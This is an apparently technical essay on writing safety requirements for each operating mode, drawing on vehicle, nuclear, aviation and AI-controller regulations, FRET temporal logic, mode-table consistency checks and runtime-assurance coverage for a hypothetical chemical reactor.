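NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Power-operated window, partition, and roof panel systems* (2011) withdrew the proposal and gave different reasons for the two groups of windows. For windows without reversal, the agency expected almost all of the benefit to be fewer pinched fingers, but it could not estimate how many fewer. A safety organisation submitted a survey of 1,001 people, of whom 33 had ever been hurt by a power window, and three of those 33 had sought medical attention. The agency had also valued each minor injury at $16,799, a figure for crash injuries that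 it now considered far too high for a pinched finger. It concluded that it did not have enough information to decide whether a requirement would be reasonable.

NHTSA did not require automatic reversal on one-touch windows because manufacturers were already fitting it to all of them voluntarily, so a rule would have brought minimal benefits at almost no cost. The agency promised to reconsider if a manufacturer dropped the practice or a new company started importing cars without it.

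The decision is defensible on costs and benefits, though "almost no cost" is also an argument for adopting the rule. The "none" is still in the matrix, so an engineer who designed a one-touch window from the standard alone could leave out automatic reversal and still comply.

A car with automatic window reversal may still lack it in one mode. According to the 2009 proposal, some systems disable reversal while the driver holds the switch in the closing position. This lets the driver shut the window when ice or a stiff seal would otherwise trigger a reversal.

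### Battery warnings in parked and charging cars

The battery of an electric car can catch fire while the car is parked or charging, with nobody in it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (2024) requires a visible and audible warning when the battery gets dangerously hot, but only in "active driving possible mode", which roughly means that pressing the accelerator would move the car. It does not require this warning when the car is parked or charging.

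NHTSA left this gap knowingly. Honeywell, whose products include sensors, had asked for an audible warning in both of the other modes, so that people could move nearby cars and leave the building. NHTSA replied that the request was outside the scope of the rule because it had not proposed a warning to bystanders, and that it needed more research into what kind of warning would work. The warning it adopted is meant to get people out of the car, so it does not help a family asleep above the garage.

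The same rule does cover all three modes in another row of the matrix. Manufacturers must document, for driving, charging and parking, how they reduce the risk that a short circuit inside one cell will set off the rest of the battery. The international regulation on which the rule is based did not require the last two. Hyundai's US technical centre objected that adding them would bring more paperwork and little safety benefit. NHTSA kept them because short circuits inside cells had caused fires in all three modes.

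| Safety function | Driving possible | Charging | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn people that the battery is overheating | Required | None | None |
| Document how the design limits a fire that starts in one cell | Required | Required | Required |

A document gives weaker protection than a working alarm, and manufacturers have to hand it over only if NHTSA asks. Extending the clause would not be enough to fill the two empty cells. The rule defines a parked car as one with its power off, so the designer would also have to provide a monitor that keeps running on its own power supply.

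Compliance becomes mandatory on 1 September 2027 for vehicles of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds) and on 1 September 2028 for heavier ones. Small-volume manufacturers get an extra year. In June 2026, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 214; Side Impact Protection* (2026) amended only some cross-references in 305a and left the 2027 date in its title.

### The shutdown rule for nuclear plants

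A nuclear reactor needs cooling even when it is shut down, because radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off heat. Workers also use the shutdown to open the reactor and take pumps and valves out of service. In the 1990s, NRC staff tried to write a rule for this period, and they began by making what was in effect a clause-by-mode matrix.

The transcript of a meeting with the agency's commissioners, NRC's *Briefing on Shutdown Risk Proposed Rule for Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), describes the comparison. The staff took six safety functions and looked up how the existing requirements protected each one at power and during shutdown. At power, the requirements covered all six comprehensively. During shutdown, the staff found several gaps:

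- **Emergency cooling.** Technical specifications are the licence conditions that state which equipment must be ready for use in each mode. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, they did not require emergency core cooling in mode 5 (cold shutdown) or mode 6 (refuelling).
- **Containment.** The sealed structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping had to be intact only in very limited conditions.
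- **Fire.** The fire rules assumed that a fire would start while the reactor was at power. Equipment for cold shutdown only had to be recoverable within 72 hours, which is far too long if the plant is already in cold shutdown and depends on it.
- **Inert gas.** Some boiling-water reactors fill the containment with inert gas at power, so the rules ask for less fire protection there. The gas is gone during shutdown, but the relaxation still applied.

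Commissioner Nils Diaz objected that the NRC's general design criteria already applied to every normal operating condition, including shutdown. Tim Collins, who led the staff's work, agreed, but said the criteria concerned whether equipment was capable of doing its job, not whether it was available on a given day. The same confusion can occur in any matrix of functions and modes. For example, a requirement that the plant have a backup pump does not fill the cell for refuelling if workers are allowed to take the pump apart then.

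The NRC had published its first draft of the rule, covering shutdown and low power, in October 1994. The draft received more than 1,000 comments, and Collins recalled only one in favour. Operators said the rule would lengthen some shutdowns by up to nine days and was unnecessary because they already took voluntary precautions. The staff wrote a second version, gave up on it, and started again in January 1997.

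The third version left out low power. Callan (1997), in *Issuance for Public Comment of Proposed Rulemaking Package*, told the commissioners that the staff had checked low-power operation, hot shutdown and the transition from hot to cold shutdown, and had concluded that the standard technical specifications already protected the important safety functions in those modes. Those cells of the matrix therefore already had clauses. The new draft covered cold shutdown and refuelling instead, and added the pools that store used fuel.

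Both sides had a reasonable case on voluntary practice. The industry had its own shutdown guidance, NUMARC 91-06, which its members treated as more or less mandatory. The NRC staff estimated that the risk of core damage was close to the agency's safety goal with this guidance in place, but far from it if they counted only the equipment that regulations required. Much of the risk came from periods when operators had partly drained the cooling system. If the water level then fell further and no pump was available to add water, even two working heat-removal systems could not recover. The staff concluded that safety during shutdown depended heavily on measures that regulations did not require.

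The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC, found in *Proposed Rulemaking for Shutdown and Fuel Storage Pool Operations* (1997) that the staff had "no coherent set of requirements" for inspecting and monitoring shutdown operations, and that regulatory attention was overdue. Yet it advised against issuing the draft for public comment. The risk estimates rested largely on judgement, and the agency's guidelines prevented the staff from giving credit for voluntary precautions, so the real risk was probably much lower. The committee wanted the staff and the industry to find a way to make existing practices enforceable without penalising the companies that had adopted them.

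The committee also rejected a suggestion that the NRC rely on its maintenance rule, which was meant to ensure that equipment could perform its safety functions but did not specify what those functions were. Any clause that seems to fill a cell can be tested the same way, by checking whether the standard specifies what the protection must do in that mode. If it doesn't, a requirement to keep the protection in good order does not help.

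The commissioners could not agree. The chairman, Shirley Jackson, did not object to publishing Callan's draft, and asked the staff where else nuclear plant safety relied on voluntary action. Greta Dicus favoured publication, but reported in October that there was no majority and proposed that the staff monitor the voluntary measures in the meantime. NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 1997* dates the Commission's decision to 11 December 1997. The shutdown rule never took effect. The staff had intended it to be section 50.67 of the NRC's regulations, a number now used for a rule on the radioactive releases operators must assume when analysing accidents.

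Part of the gap has closed since then. The NRC amended the maintenance rule in 1999, so operators now have to assess and manage the added risk before maintenance, including during shutdown. But the standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors still require emergency core cooling only in modes 1 to 4.

*2018 Status of "Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment"* (Wakefield, 2018) describes a standard for calculating risk at low power and during shutdown. The standard failed four ballots between 2005 and 2013 before it was approved for trial use, and the NRC did not require anyone to use it. Despite its title, the trial version was written mainly for shutdown, because its drafters came to think that the models for full power represented low power better. It also excluded fires inside the plant, on the grounds that the equipment changes too often during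 shutdown to make the analysis manageable. The regulations also covered fire during shutdown poorly, so neither they nor the standard could make up for the gap in the other.

### How far current rules cover learned controllers

Rules that mention machine learning are starting to appear, but most depend on what the learned component is for, and few distinguish between operating modes.

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Before a manufacturer can sell a machine, an independent body must assess any system in it that has "self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform a safety function. This would include a network that recognises a person and stops a saw, but not one that only moves the saw, with a conventional light curtain to stop it. A learned controller inside conventional protection therefore mostly avoids the regulation's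 strictest procedure.

The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems in general not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. It isn't clear whether these requirements apply to a network whose weights never change after delivery, since it no longer evolves, but a cautious manufacturer would assume that they do.

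The regulation is more helpful on modes than most. It carries over an older requirement for machines that must sometimes run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, as they often do during setup or maintenance. The mode selector must then disable the other modes, allow dangerous movements only while somebody holds a control, and restrict the machine to safer conditions such as reduced speed. These clauses can fill several maintenance cells in a matrix. However, they do not specify the safe response, and cutting power to a robot that is holding up a load may be dangerous.

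The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. These duties cover learned components that serve as safety components in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. The duties mostly do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the EU intends to add similar requirements to the laws for those sectors.

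Even when the duties apply, they will fill few cells on their own. The Act requires a system to be robust for its intended purpose and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make it so. It has no separate requirements for start-up, standby or shutdown. A manufacturer that described the intended purpose as "controlling the reactor during production" might satisfy the Act without considering the other eight modes.

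ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a joint technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, goes further into the engineering. It sorts uses of AI by how closely they are involved in safety, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that is separated enough that it cannot affect safety. It also discusses conventional supervision of an AI component as a way to reduce risk. But as a technical report, it contains only guidance, with no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to make the guidance firmer.

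ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft.

None of these documents has a clause that applies to the example reactor and covers blocking a dangerous command from a network that has no fault. Clause 4 of the company standard applies only after a part has failed. All nine cells in that row are therefore "none", and the reactor's engineers have to write the requirements themselves.

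## Writing a requirement that holds in each mode

An empty cell in the matrix needs a requirement that somebody can test. For charged standby, the hazard analysis has already produced a rough version: the cooling valve must open whenever a batch in the idle vessel is warming. No tester could pass or fail a system on that sentence, because it leaves out how warm, how soon, and which part of the system has to open the valve. Five details are needed:

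| Detail | Question | Answer for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Mode or condition | When does the duty apply? | In charged standby, once the contents reach 100 °C |
| Component | What has to act? | The protection system, which is separate from the network |
| Action | What must it do? | Open the cooling valve |
| Time limit | By when? | Within 5 seconds |
| Missing measurement | What if there is no believable reading? | Treat the batch as hot |

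The 100 °C and the 5 seconds are placeholders until the engineers calculate the real limits. The action should be one that an instrument can confirm. "Command the valve to open" would be a poor choice, because a system could meet this requirement with its valve stuck shut.

Writers often forget the last row. In many programming languages, comparing a missing number with 100 returns false, so a program that only checks whether the temperature is at least 100 °C will treat the batch as cool when the thermometer is broken.

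Poor specification is a common cause of control failures. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports an HSE analysis of 34 incidents, in which inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%, compared with 20% for changes made after commissioning. The sample is small (44% is 15 incidents), and HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reused the analysis unchanged from its 1995 edition, so the figure is only a rough guide to a plant built today.

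### Free text, EARS and FRET

In free text, an engineer might write, "The cooling should come on promptly if an idle batch gets too hot." One reader may take "idle" to include a pause during production, and another may take "should" as advice. According to the paper that introduced the *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*, such problems inevitably spread from top-level requirements to those derived from them.

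EARS keeps ordinary language but gives each kind of requirement a fixed opening word. Glinz, in *Requirements Engineering I*, lists the patterns with examples from aircraft engines:

| Opening word | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always applies | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed |
| While | Applies during a state | While the aircraft is in flight, keep the fuel flow above a minimum |
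| When | Responds to an event | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, switch it on |
| If ... then | Responds to something unwanted | If the airspeed fault flag is set, then use modelled airspeed |
| Where | Applies only if the equipment is fitted | Where there is an overspeed protection function, test it before the flight |

Writers can combine the patterns. The reactor's requirement then reads, "While the reactor is in charged standby, if the temperature reading reaches 100 °C or is missing, then the protection system shall open the cooling valve within 5 seconds."

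This version is much better, and an operator can read it without training. But it doesn't clearly cover a batch that is already at 110 °C when the reactor enters charged standby. The reading never "reaches" 100 °C in that mode, so if the programmer checks only for the moment of crossing, the valve will stay shut.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) removes this ambiguity by giving every phrase one mathematical meaning. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe its sentences as having up to seven fields: scope (the mode), condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. In FRET's language, the reactor's requirement could read:

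> Upon charged_standby & hot_or_missing protection_system shall within 5 seconds satisfy cooling_valve_open

FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, print its translation of a sentence with the same structure. Putting the reactor's terms into that pattern by hand gives:

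**G((¬c ∧ X c) → X F[0,5] v) ∧ (c → F[0,5] v)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | The reactor is in charged standby, and the reading is at least 100 °C or missing |
| v | The cooling valve is open |
| ¬ | Not |
| ∧ | And |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| G | At every time step from now on |
| X | At the next time step |
| F[0,5] | At some time step between now and 5 steps from now |

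The part before the middle ∧ gives the valve 5 seconds to open each time c changes from false to true. The part after that ∧ covers a run that begins with c already true. The formula now covers a batch that enters charged standby at 110 °C, because c becomes true when the mode begins.

A tester can now tell whether any recording passes. If the reading is 99 °C at second 10 and 101 °C at second 11, the valve must be open at some point from second 11 to second 16. If it first opens at second 17, the recording fails. The formula's interval is in time steps, so a system that takes ten readings a second needs F[0,50] instead.

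It is also easier to see in the formula than in the English that the valve only has to be open at one time step. The system would comply even if the valve opened for a second and shut again while the batch kept heating. The engineers therefore need a second requirement that keeps the valve open until the batch has cooled to, say, 80 °C.

A monitor running in the plant has no data on whether the valve will open later. FRET therefore also produces a version of each formula that refers only to the past. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes this version in explaining how to turn FRET requirements into monitors for robots. For the reactor, a monitor using the past-only version would raise an alarm if c became true more than 5 seconds ago and the valve has not been open since.

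Doing this for a whole system can take a lot of work. Chakraborty and colleagues took ten weeks to turn 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed into 117 distinct FRET requirements. This included about ten hours of questions to an expert on the robot. Some sentences contained several duties and had to be split, while others expressed the same duty in different words.

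They also had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. Detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that misses one potential collision in ten would satisfy this, which seems a low standard for a machine pulling a sleeve over somebody's arm. The 0.9 came from the expert's experience in the laboratory, and translating it into logic didn't justify it. But a reviewer can object to 0.9 more easily than to "high".

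Once requirements are in logic, software can check whether any system could satisfy all of them. For the dressing robot, the check found a conflict. One requirement made the robot confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk. Another applied when background noise was drowning out the speech, and made the robot use several forms of input before confirming. The robot cannot do both when it gets an ambiguous command in a noisy room. The check also found errors at the first time step in four of the six groups of requirements, because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. The reactor's engineers could easily make the same omission by not specifying which position the valve is in before the first temperature reading arrives.

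### In a mode, on entering it, and until leaving it

Suppose the engineers want the heater off during standby. Here are three ways to write it, with s for "the reactor is in standby" and o for "the heater is off":

| Wording | Formula | When heating is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| In standby, the heater shall always be off | G(s → o) | Throughout every standby |
| On entering standby, the heater shall be off | G((¬s ∧ X s) → X o) ∧ (s → o) | At the first moment of each standby |
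| The heater shall stay off until the reactor leaves standby | o W ¬s | From the start of the run until the reactor is first out of standby |

The symbol W means "until", but the second condition need never become true. If the requirement used the stronger "until", written U, a reactor that stayed in standby forever would violate it.

Suppose the reactor starts the day in production and enters standby at noon with the heater off. At 12:20, the network turns the heater on. This breaks the first requirement but not the second, since the heater was off at noon. It doesn't break the third either, because the reactor was already out of standby at the start of the day, so the third requirement never obliged the heater to be off. For "until" to cover every standby, the engineers have to apply it from the moment of entry: on entering standby, the heater shall be off and stay off until the reactor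 leaves standby.

If the writer of a FRET requirement leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", as Mavridou and colleagues explain. "In standby the heater shall satisfy heater_off" therefore allows hours of heating, provided that the heater is off at some moment before the reactor leaves standby. The writer has to add "always" to require that the heater stay off throughout standby.

A requirement that names no mode applies all the time. In one set of 42 requirements in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), 38 had no mode. That may be fine for a system with only one mode. In the reactor, a rule to open the cooling valve whenever the temperature reading is missing would also apply during maintenance, so the valve would open when a technician unplugged the thermometer.

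A mode change can also interrupt a protective action. In the FRET sentence above, the mode is part of the condition that triggers the 5-second limit, so the limit still applies if the mode changes. If the thermometer fails in charged standby and someone selects maintenance two seconds later, the valve still has to open within the next three seconds. With "in charged_standby" as the scope, the requirement would end with the mode, and a batch could lose its cooling because an operator changed the mode at the wrong moment. Neither version is right for every transition, so each transition that can interrupt a protective action needs its own requirement.

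### Checking that every condition falls in exactly one row

All these requirements assume that the system can tell which mode it is in. Engineers often define the modes in a table, with one row per mode, and two checks can find mistakes in it. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, call them Coverage and Disjointness. If the conditions are c₁ to cₙ:

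- **Coverage:** c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ ... ∨ cₙ is always true, where ∨ means "or". Every possible situation falls in some row.
- **Disjointness:** cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is always false for any two different rows. No situation falls in two rows.

Suppose a simple version of the reactor's mode selector looks only at the feed, as a percentage of full flow, and at the heater:

| Mode | Feed | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 50% or more | Either |
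| Low load | From 10% to 50% inclusive | Either |
| Start-up | Zero | On |
| Standby | Zero | Off |

Disjointness requires checking each pair of rows for overlap, and four rows make six pairs. Start-up and standby cannot overlap, because the heater cannot be both on and off. Neither can overlap with production or low load, because those two modes need some feed, and start-up and standby allow none. Production and low load do overlap, because both include a feed of exactly 50%. At that feed, the system could apply either mode's trip, depending on which row the code checks first.

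To check Coverage, it helps to go through the whole range of feed. The table covers zero feed, with the heater on or off, and any feed of 10% or more, but no row covers a feed above zero and below 10%. This gap is serious because real flow meters rarely read exactly zero. A reading of 0.3% on an idle plant would take the reactor out of standby and leave it in no mode.

The overlap is easy to repair. Low load needs the earlier trip, so it is safer to give the 50% point to that mode and change production to "more than 50%". The gap needs a decision about what the plant is doing at 5% feed. If that is a normal part of starting the feed, the engineers should extend a mode to include it or add a new one. If it should never happen, the table needs a default row:

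| Mode | Feed | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Production | More than 50% | Either |
| Low load | From 10% to 50% inclusive | Either |
| Start-up | Zero, within the meter's error | On |
| Standby | Zero, within the meter's error | Off |
| Unlisted | Anything else, including a missing reading | Either |

The default row needs an action, and stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots with learned control, gives the example of a balancing robot. For the reactor, a reasonable default is to disconnect the network, turn off the heater and the feed, and sound an alarm. The system should also open the cooling valve unless someone has taken out the maintenance keys, which the permissive releases only when the vessel is empty.

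A table with an "anything else" row always passes the Coverage check, even if the designers have forgotten half the plant's modes. The engineers should therefore run the check before they add that row and look at each gap it finds.

### What the checks found in aircraft specifications

Heitmeyer and her colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory ran both checks on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft, and published the results in a 1996 paper. The requirements document used the tables of the Software Cost Reduction method, which engineers had developed in the 1970s to describe such software precisely. A team of computer scientists at the laboratory, including one of the paper's authors, had already reviewed the document carefully, as had a second team made up of the engineers who maintained the software.

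| | Condition tables | Mode transition tables |
|---|---|---|
| What they define | The value of an output in each mode | Which event leads from one mode to another |
| Size | 36 tables with 98 rows | 3 tables with 700 rows and 48 modes |
| Checks | Coverage and Disjointness | Disjointness only |
| Problems reported | 19 | 57 |
| Real errors | 17, all missing cases | Most of the 57, all overlaps |

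The whole analysis took about four minutes of computer time. Among the 57 overlaps, a few probably involved events that could never happen.

The human reviewers had caught every overlap in the condition tables but not the missing cases. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reader can find an overlap from the table alone. To notice a missing case, the reader has to know every value a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or absent from it. Nine of the 17 errors came from one variable with three possible values, for which the tables covered only two. Three more arose because nobody had updated some of the tables after a revision added a fourth steering phase. The reactor's engineers face the same risk after adding charged standby to their list, since every table that depends on the mode now needs another row.

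The transition tables were too long for people to check reliably, and one ran to more than 14 pages. In one overlap, the Doppler radar becoming available could move the navigation system from its inertial mode into either of two other modes when the latitude was between 70 and 80 degrees and several other conditions held.

The transition tables were not checked for Coverage, because the method leaves the mode unchanged by default when no row matches an event. This keeps the tables short, but the tool cannot distinguish an event that should not change the mode from one that the writers forgot. For a reactor, staying in the same mode may be the wrong response to a forgotten event.

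Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson did similar work on TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in commercial aircraft. Their team wrote the TCAS II requirements in RSML, a language of state diagrams and tables, and used a prototype tool to check that the specification gave a response to every possible input and never gave conflicting ones. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the tool covered large portions of the specification and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed. In the most complex parts, though, it sometimes produced an overwhelming number of false reports, and some of the real errors were unexpectedly hard to correct. A tool like this will keep reporting physically impossible combinations of conditions unless engineers give it a list of them.

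Both checks take little effort compared with doing the same work by hand. Reviewers of the shutdown systems at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada checked such properties manually, in documents weighing 40 kilograms, as part of a certification that cost over $40 million. But neither check detects a wrong action in a row, so a table that specifies turning the heater on in every mode would pass both.

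### Mars Polar Lander

A requirement can also fail because a known fact about the hardware never reaches the people who write the software. Such a failure probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999.

The lander was supposed to descend on a parachute, unfold its three legs, and then use its engines for the last part. A magnetic sensor in each leg would detect the ground, and the software would then turn off the engines. Tests on similar hardware showed that unfolding a leg could jolt its sensor into giving a brief false touchdown signal. The software accepted a signal that lasted two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals lasted that long, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

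The false signals would have come while the lander was still on its parachute, when the software was not yet using the sensors to control the engines. The software began using them at a height of 40 metres. With a touchdown already recorded, it would have shut down the engines immediately. Dr. Dobb's gives the impact speed as 22 metres per second. No flight data confirm this sequence, because the lander was designed not to transmit during the descent, so investigators could not rule out other causes.

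Engineers knew about the false signals. Dr. Dobb's reports that the flight software was meant to ignore them, but that the requirement did not describe them specifically, so the software designers did not properly account for them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying that the system was immune to such signals.

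A leg test before launch should have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and produced no signals. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. When engineers later tested a similar lander, the sensors tripped in four out of five attempts, Spaceflight Now reported.

The lander's behaviour fits the exact meaning of "upon" in FRET. A requirement such as "in final descent, upon touchdown, cut the engines" applies when the touchdown signal becomes true, and also if it is already true when final descent begins. In the reactor, the second case opens the valve for a batch that enters charged standby at 110 °C. In the lander, it would have cut the engines while the craft was still in the air, causing a crash. The designers needed another requirement, such as "On entering final descent, the software shall discard all earlier touchdown signals."

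Another defence is to filter out short signals. FRET's condition for this, persisted(n, p), becomes true once p has held for n + 1 consecutive readings. The lander's rule was equivalent to persisted(1, touchdown), which was too short for the signals its own legs produced. Suppose that starting the reactor's agitator causes an electrical spike of up to one second on the thermometer's wire, and the system takes a reading every half second. The spike can then affect three consecutive readings, so the filter must require at least four, which is written persisted(3, hot). The fourth reading comes 1.5 seconds after the first, which uses almost a third of the 5 seconds allowed for opening the valve. The software requirement should state the spike's length and cause, so that nobody later shortens the filter to make the system respond faster.

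### Weakening a requirement on purpose

When a system cannot meet its normal requirements because something it relies on has failed, some of those requirements have to be relaxed, and the designers have to choose which. Otherwise, the specification may allow the system to do anything.

This happens because many specifications consist of assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees that the system must fulfil as long as the assumptions are true. The reactor's specification might assume that cooling water is always available and guarantee that the contents stay below 180 °C. If the water fails, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies, so the controller could turn the heater to full without violating the specification.

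In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) developed a method for revising a specification after the system observes something that the assumptions ruled out. They call one requirement weaker than another if it allows every behaviour that the other allows and at least one more. For example, "open the valve within 20 seconds" is weaker than "open the valve within 5 seconds". The weakest requirement allows everything, so the aim is to weaken as little as possible.

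Their main example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two devices access to a shared data connection. Its specification has four guarantees. The first two ensure that each device eventually gets access after requesting it. The third forbids giving both devices access at once, and the fourth forbids giving either device access while the connection is locked. The specification also assumes that the connection is never locked, but in the example someone locks it during operation.

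An earlier repair method dropped the assumption, but it also dropped the ban on giving access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues show that this was unnecessary. With a, g₁ and g₂ standing for "the connection is unlocked", "device 1 has access" and "device 2 has access", either of these weaker assumptions preserves all four guarantees:

- **G((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a):** nobody locks the connection while a device has access.
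- **G F a:** whenever the connection is locked, it will eventually be unlocked.

In all five of the paper's case studies, the method found revisions that kept every original guarantee. When two revisions make equivalent assumptions, the one with the stronger guarantees is preferred.

The weaker assumptions must still be true. Seeing one lock while neither device had access does not show that nobody will ever lock the connection during access. According to the paper, designers may choose assumptions because they make the guarantees achievable, even when the real environment behaves differently.

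"Eventually" is also too weak for most physical hazards. If the reactor's engineers replaced "cooling water is always available" with "cooling water always comes back eventually", the logic might work but the batch could still overheat. A batch at 150 °C, warming by 2.5 °C a minute, would reach 180 °C in 12 minutes. The assumption needs a time limit, such as five minutes, and something physical to support it, such as a reserve tank.

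Engineers should rank the guarantees by importance before anything fails and write down which ones they will never relax. Logical strength does not measure importance. Suppose a failure forces them to give up either "keep the batch within 5 °C of its target" or "keep the batch below 180 °C while the target is changing". Neither requirement is weaker than the other by the formal definition, but losing the first may only spoil a product, while losing the second may burst the vessel.

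If power fails in charged standby, a motor-driven cooling valve has to wait 15 seconds for the backup generator, so it cannot open within the usual 5 seconds. The reactor's engineers could write a weaker requirement for this transition: "If mains power fails in charged standby and the temperature reading is at least 100 °C or missing, then the protection system shall open the cooling valve within 20 seconds." At 2.5 °C a minute, the batch would warm by only about 0.6 °C in the extra 15 seconds, but in a fast reaction at 20 °C a minute it would warm by 5 °C, which the engineers would have to subtract from the setpoint. Alternatively, they could keep the 5-second limit by fitting a valve that a spring opens when the power fails.

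## Choosing a monitor and a recovery function for each mode

In charged standby, the protection system must open the cooling valve within 5 seconds. A system could meet this requirement every time and the vessel could still burst, because nobody has shown that opening the valve cools an unstirred batch. For each mode, engineers need evidence that a monitor can detect the danger and that the recovery function works in that mode.

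### The coverage rule in ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, turns this into a rule for aircraft. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it mainly for drones. The standard applies to any "complex function", meaning a component that has not gone through aviation's usual assurance process. A neural network is one example, and a human pilot can be another.

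Four kinds of component surround the complex function, and all four need assurance:

| Component | What it does | In the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Rejects impossible data and checks that readings are consistent with each other | Rejects a reading of 900 °C, or a jump of 40 °C in one second |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who controls the plant | Compares the temperature with a limit |
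| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source | Connects either the network or the recovery function to the valves |
| Recovery function | Produces an output that keeps the system safe | Turns off the heater and feed, and opens the cooling valve fully |

To find the coverage, designers list the operating points at which they expect the aircraft to operate, such as each combination of speed and height. They work out where each recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and where each monitor can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is the set of points that appear in both results:

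**D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ ...) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ ...)**

D_RF1 is the set of points at which recovery function 1 works, and D_M1 is the set at which monitor 1 works. The symbol ∪ joins sets, and ∩ keeps only the points they share. Coverage is the percentage of points on the original list that are in D_RTA. It is unrelated to the Coverage check on mode tables, which tests only whether every situation falls in some row.

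*ASTM F3269*, a 2021 paper on the draft standard by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, gives designers two options for a gap in coverage: develop a new monitor or recovery function, or disallow operation at those points. The published edition of the standard requires designers to ensure that the system operates only within the coverage they have computed.

A design can satisfy the formula and still fail in practice. Suppose one monitor and one recovery function work in charged standby, but the monitor is programmed to select a different recovery function that does not work there. The formula still counts charged standby as covered. F3269 addresses this by separately requiring the monitor to select a "suitable" recovery function. It is safer to count pairs from the start, treating a point as covered only if the monitor that works there selects a recovery function that also works there.

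The standard also notes that coverage can consist of disconnected sets. In a system with modes, production and standby might both have full coverage while the transition between them has none. Transitions therefore need their own rows in the coverage table.

### What changed between the draft and the published standard

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the components around a complex function must meet the assurance level that the function's job calls for. If an autopilot failure would call for level A, the highest, then the monitor, switch and recovery function need level A too. The published edition instead requires whatever level the specification of the larger system sets, and recommends basing that level on the hazard that a failure of the complex function would create. For a single monitor guarding against a fatal failure, the result will probably be the same, but the published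 edition also lets designers combine several monitors to reach the required level.

The published edition is stricter than the draft about whether the recovery function will be ready. The draft left this out of its requirements as a matter of implementation. ASTM now requires the recovery function's output to be available at the moment of selection, and requires designers to detect and handle failures of the protective components. The recovery function only "should" inform the monitor when it cannot provide an output, which the standard defines as a recommendation. A designer would be wise to treat this recommendation as compulsory, because a monitor without this information may hand control to a recovery function that isn't working.

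Mike Vukas of the US Federal Aviation Administration contributed an example that ASTM kept as an appendix to the published edition. In it, a learned autopilot continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the assured components take control. The pilot is a second recovery function and can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the yoke. These two layers of protection are not equally good in every mode. A pilot may have minutes to notice a fault at cruising height but only a second or two just before touchdown.

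### The coverage table for the example reactor

The reactor's engineers start with one monitor, a temperature trip on a thermometer halfway up the vessel, and one recovery function, full cooling. Full cooling turns off the heater and feed and opens the cooling valve, but does not affect the agitator. The table has a row for each of the nine modes and one for the 15 seconds after a power failure.

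| Mode or transition | Temperature monitor | Full cooling | Filling or closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Works | Works | No gap |
| Low load | Works with an earlier trip | Works | No gap once the trip is set |
| Shutdown | Works | Works | No gap |
| Start-up | Reads air until liquid reaches the thermometer | Works | Close: no heating until a level switch confirms enough liquid |
| Standby | Reads air, so it responds late to a hot heater | No liquid to cool | Close: a relay disconnects the heater while the vessel is empty |
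| Charged standby | May miss a hot layer | Weak, because the agitator is off | Fill: more thermometers, and start the agitator along with the cooling |
| Maintenance | May be unplugged | May injure someone | Close: no work unless the vessel is empty, with heater and valves locked |
| Recovery | Works | May already be failing | Fill: a second recovery function |
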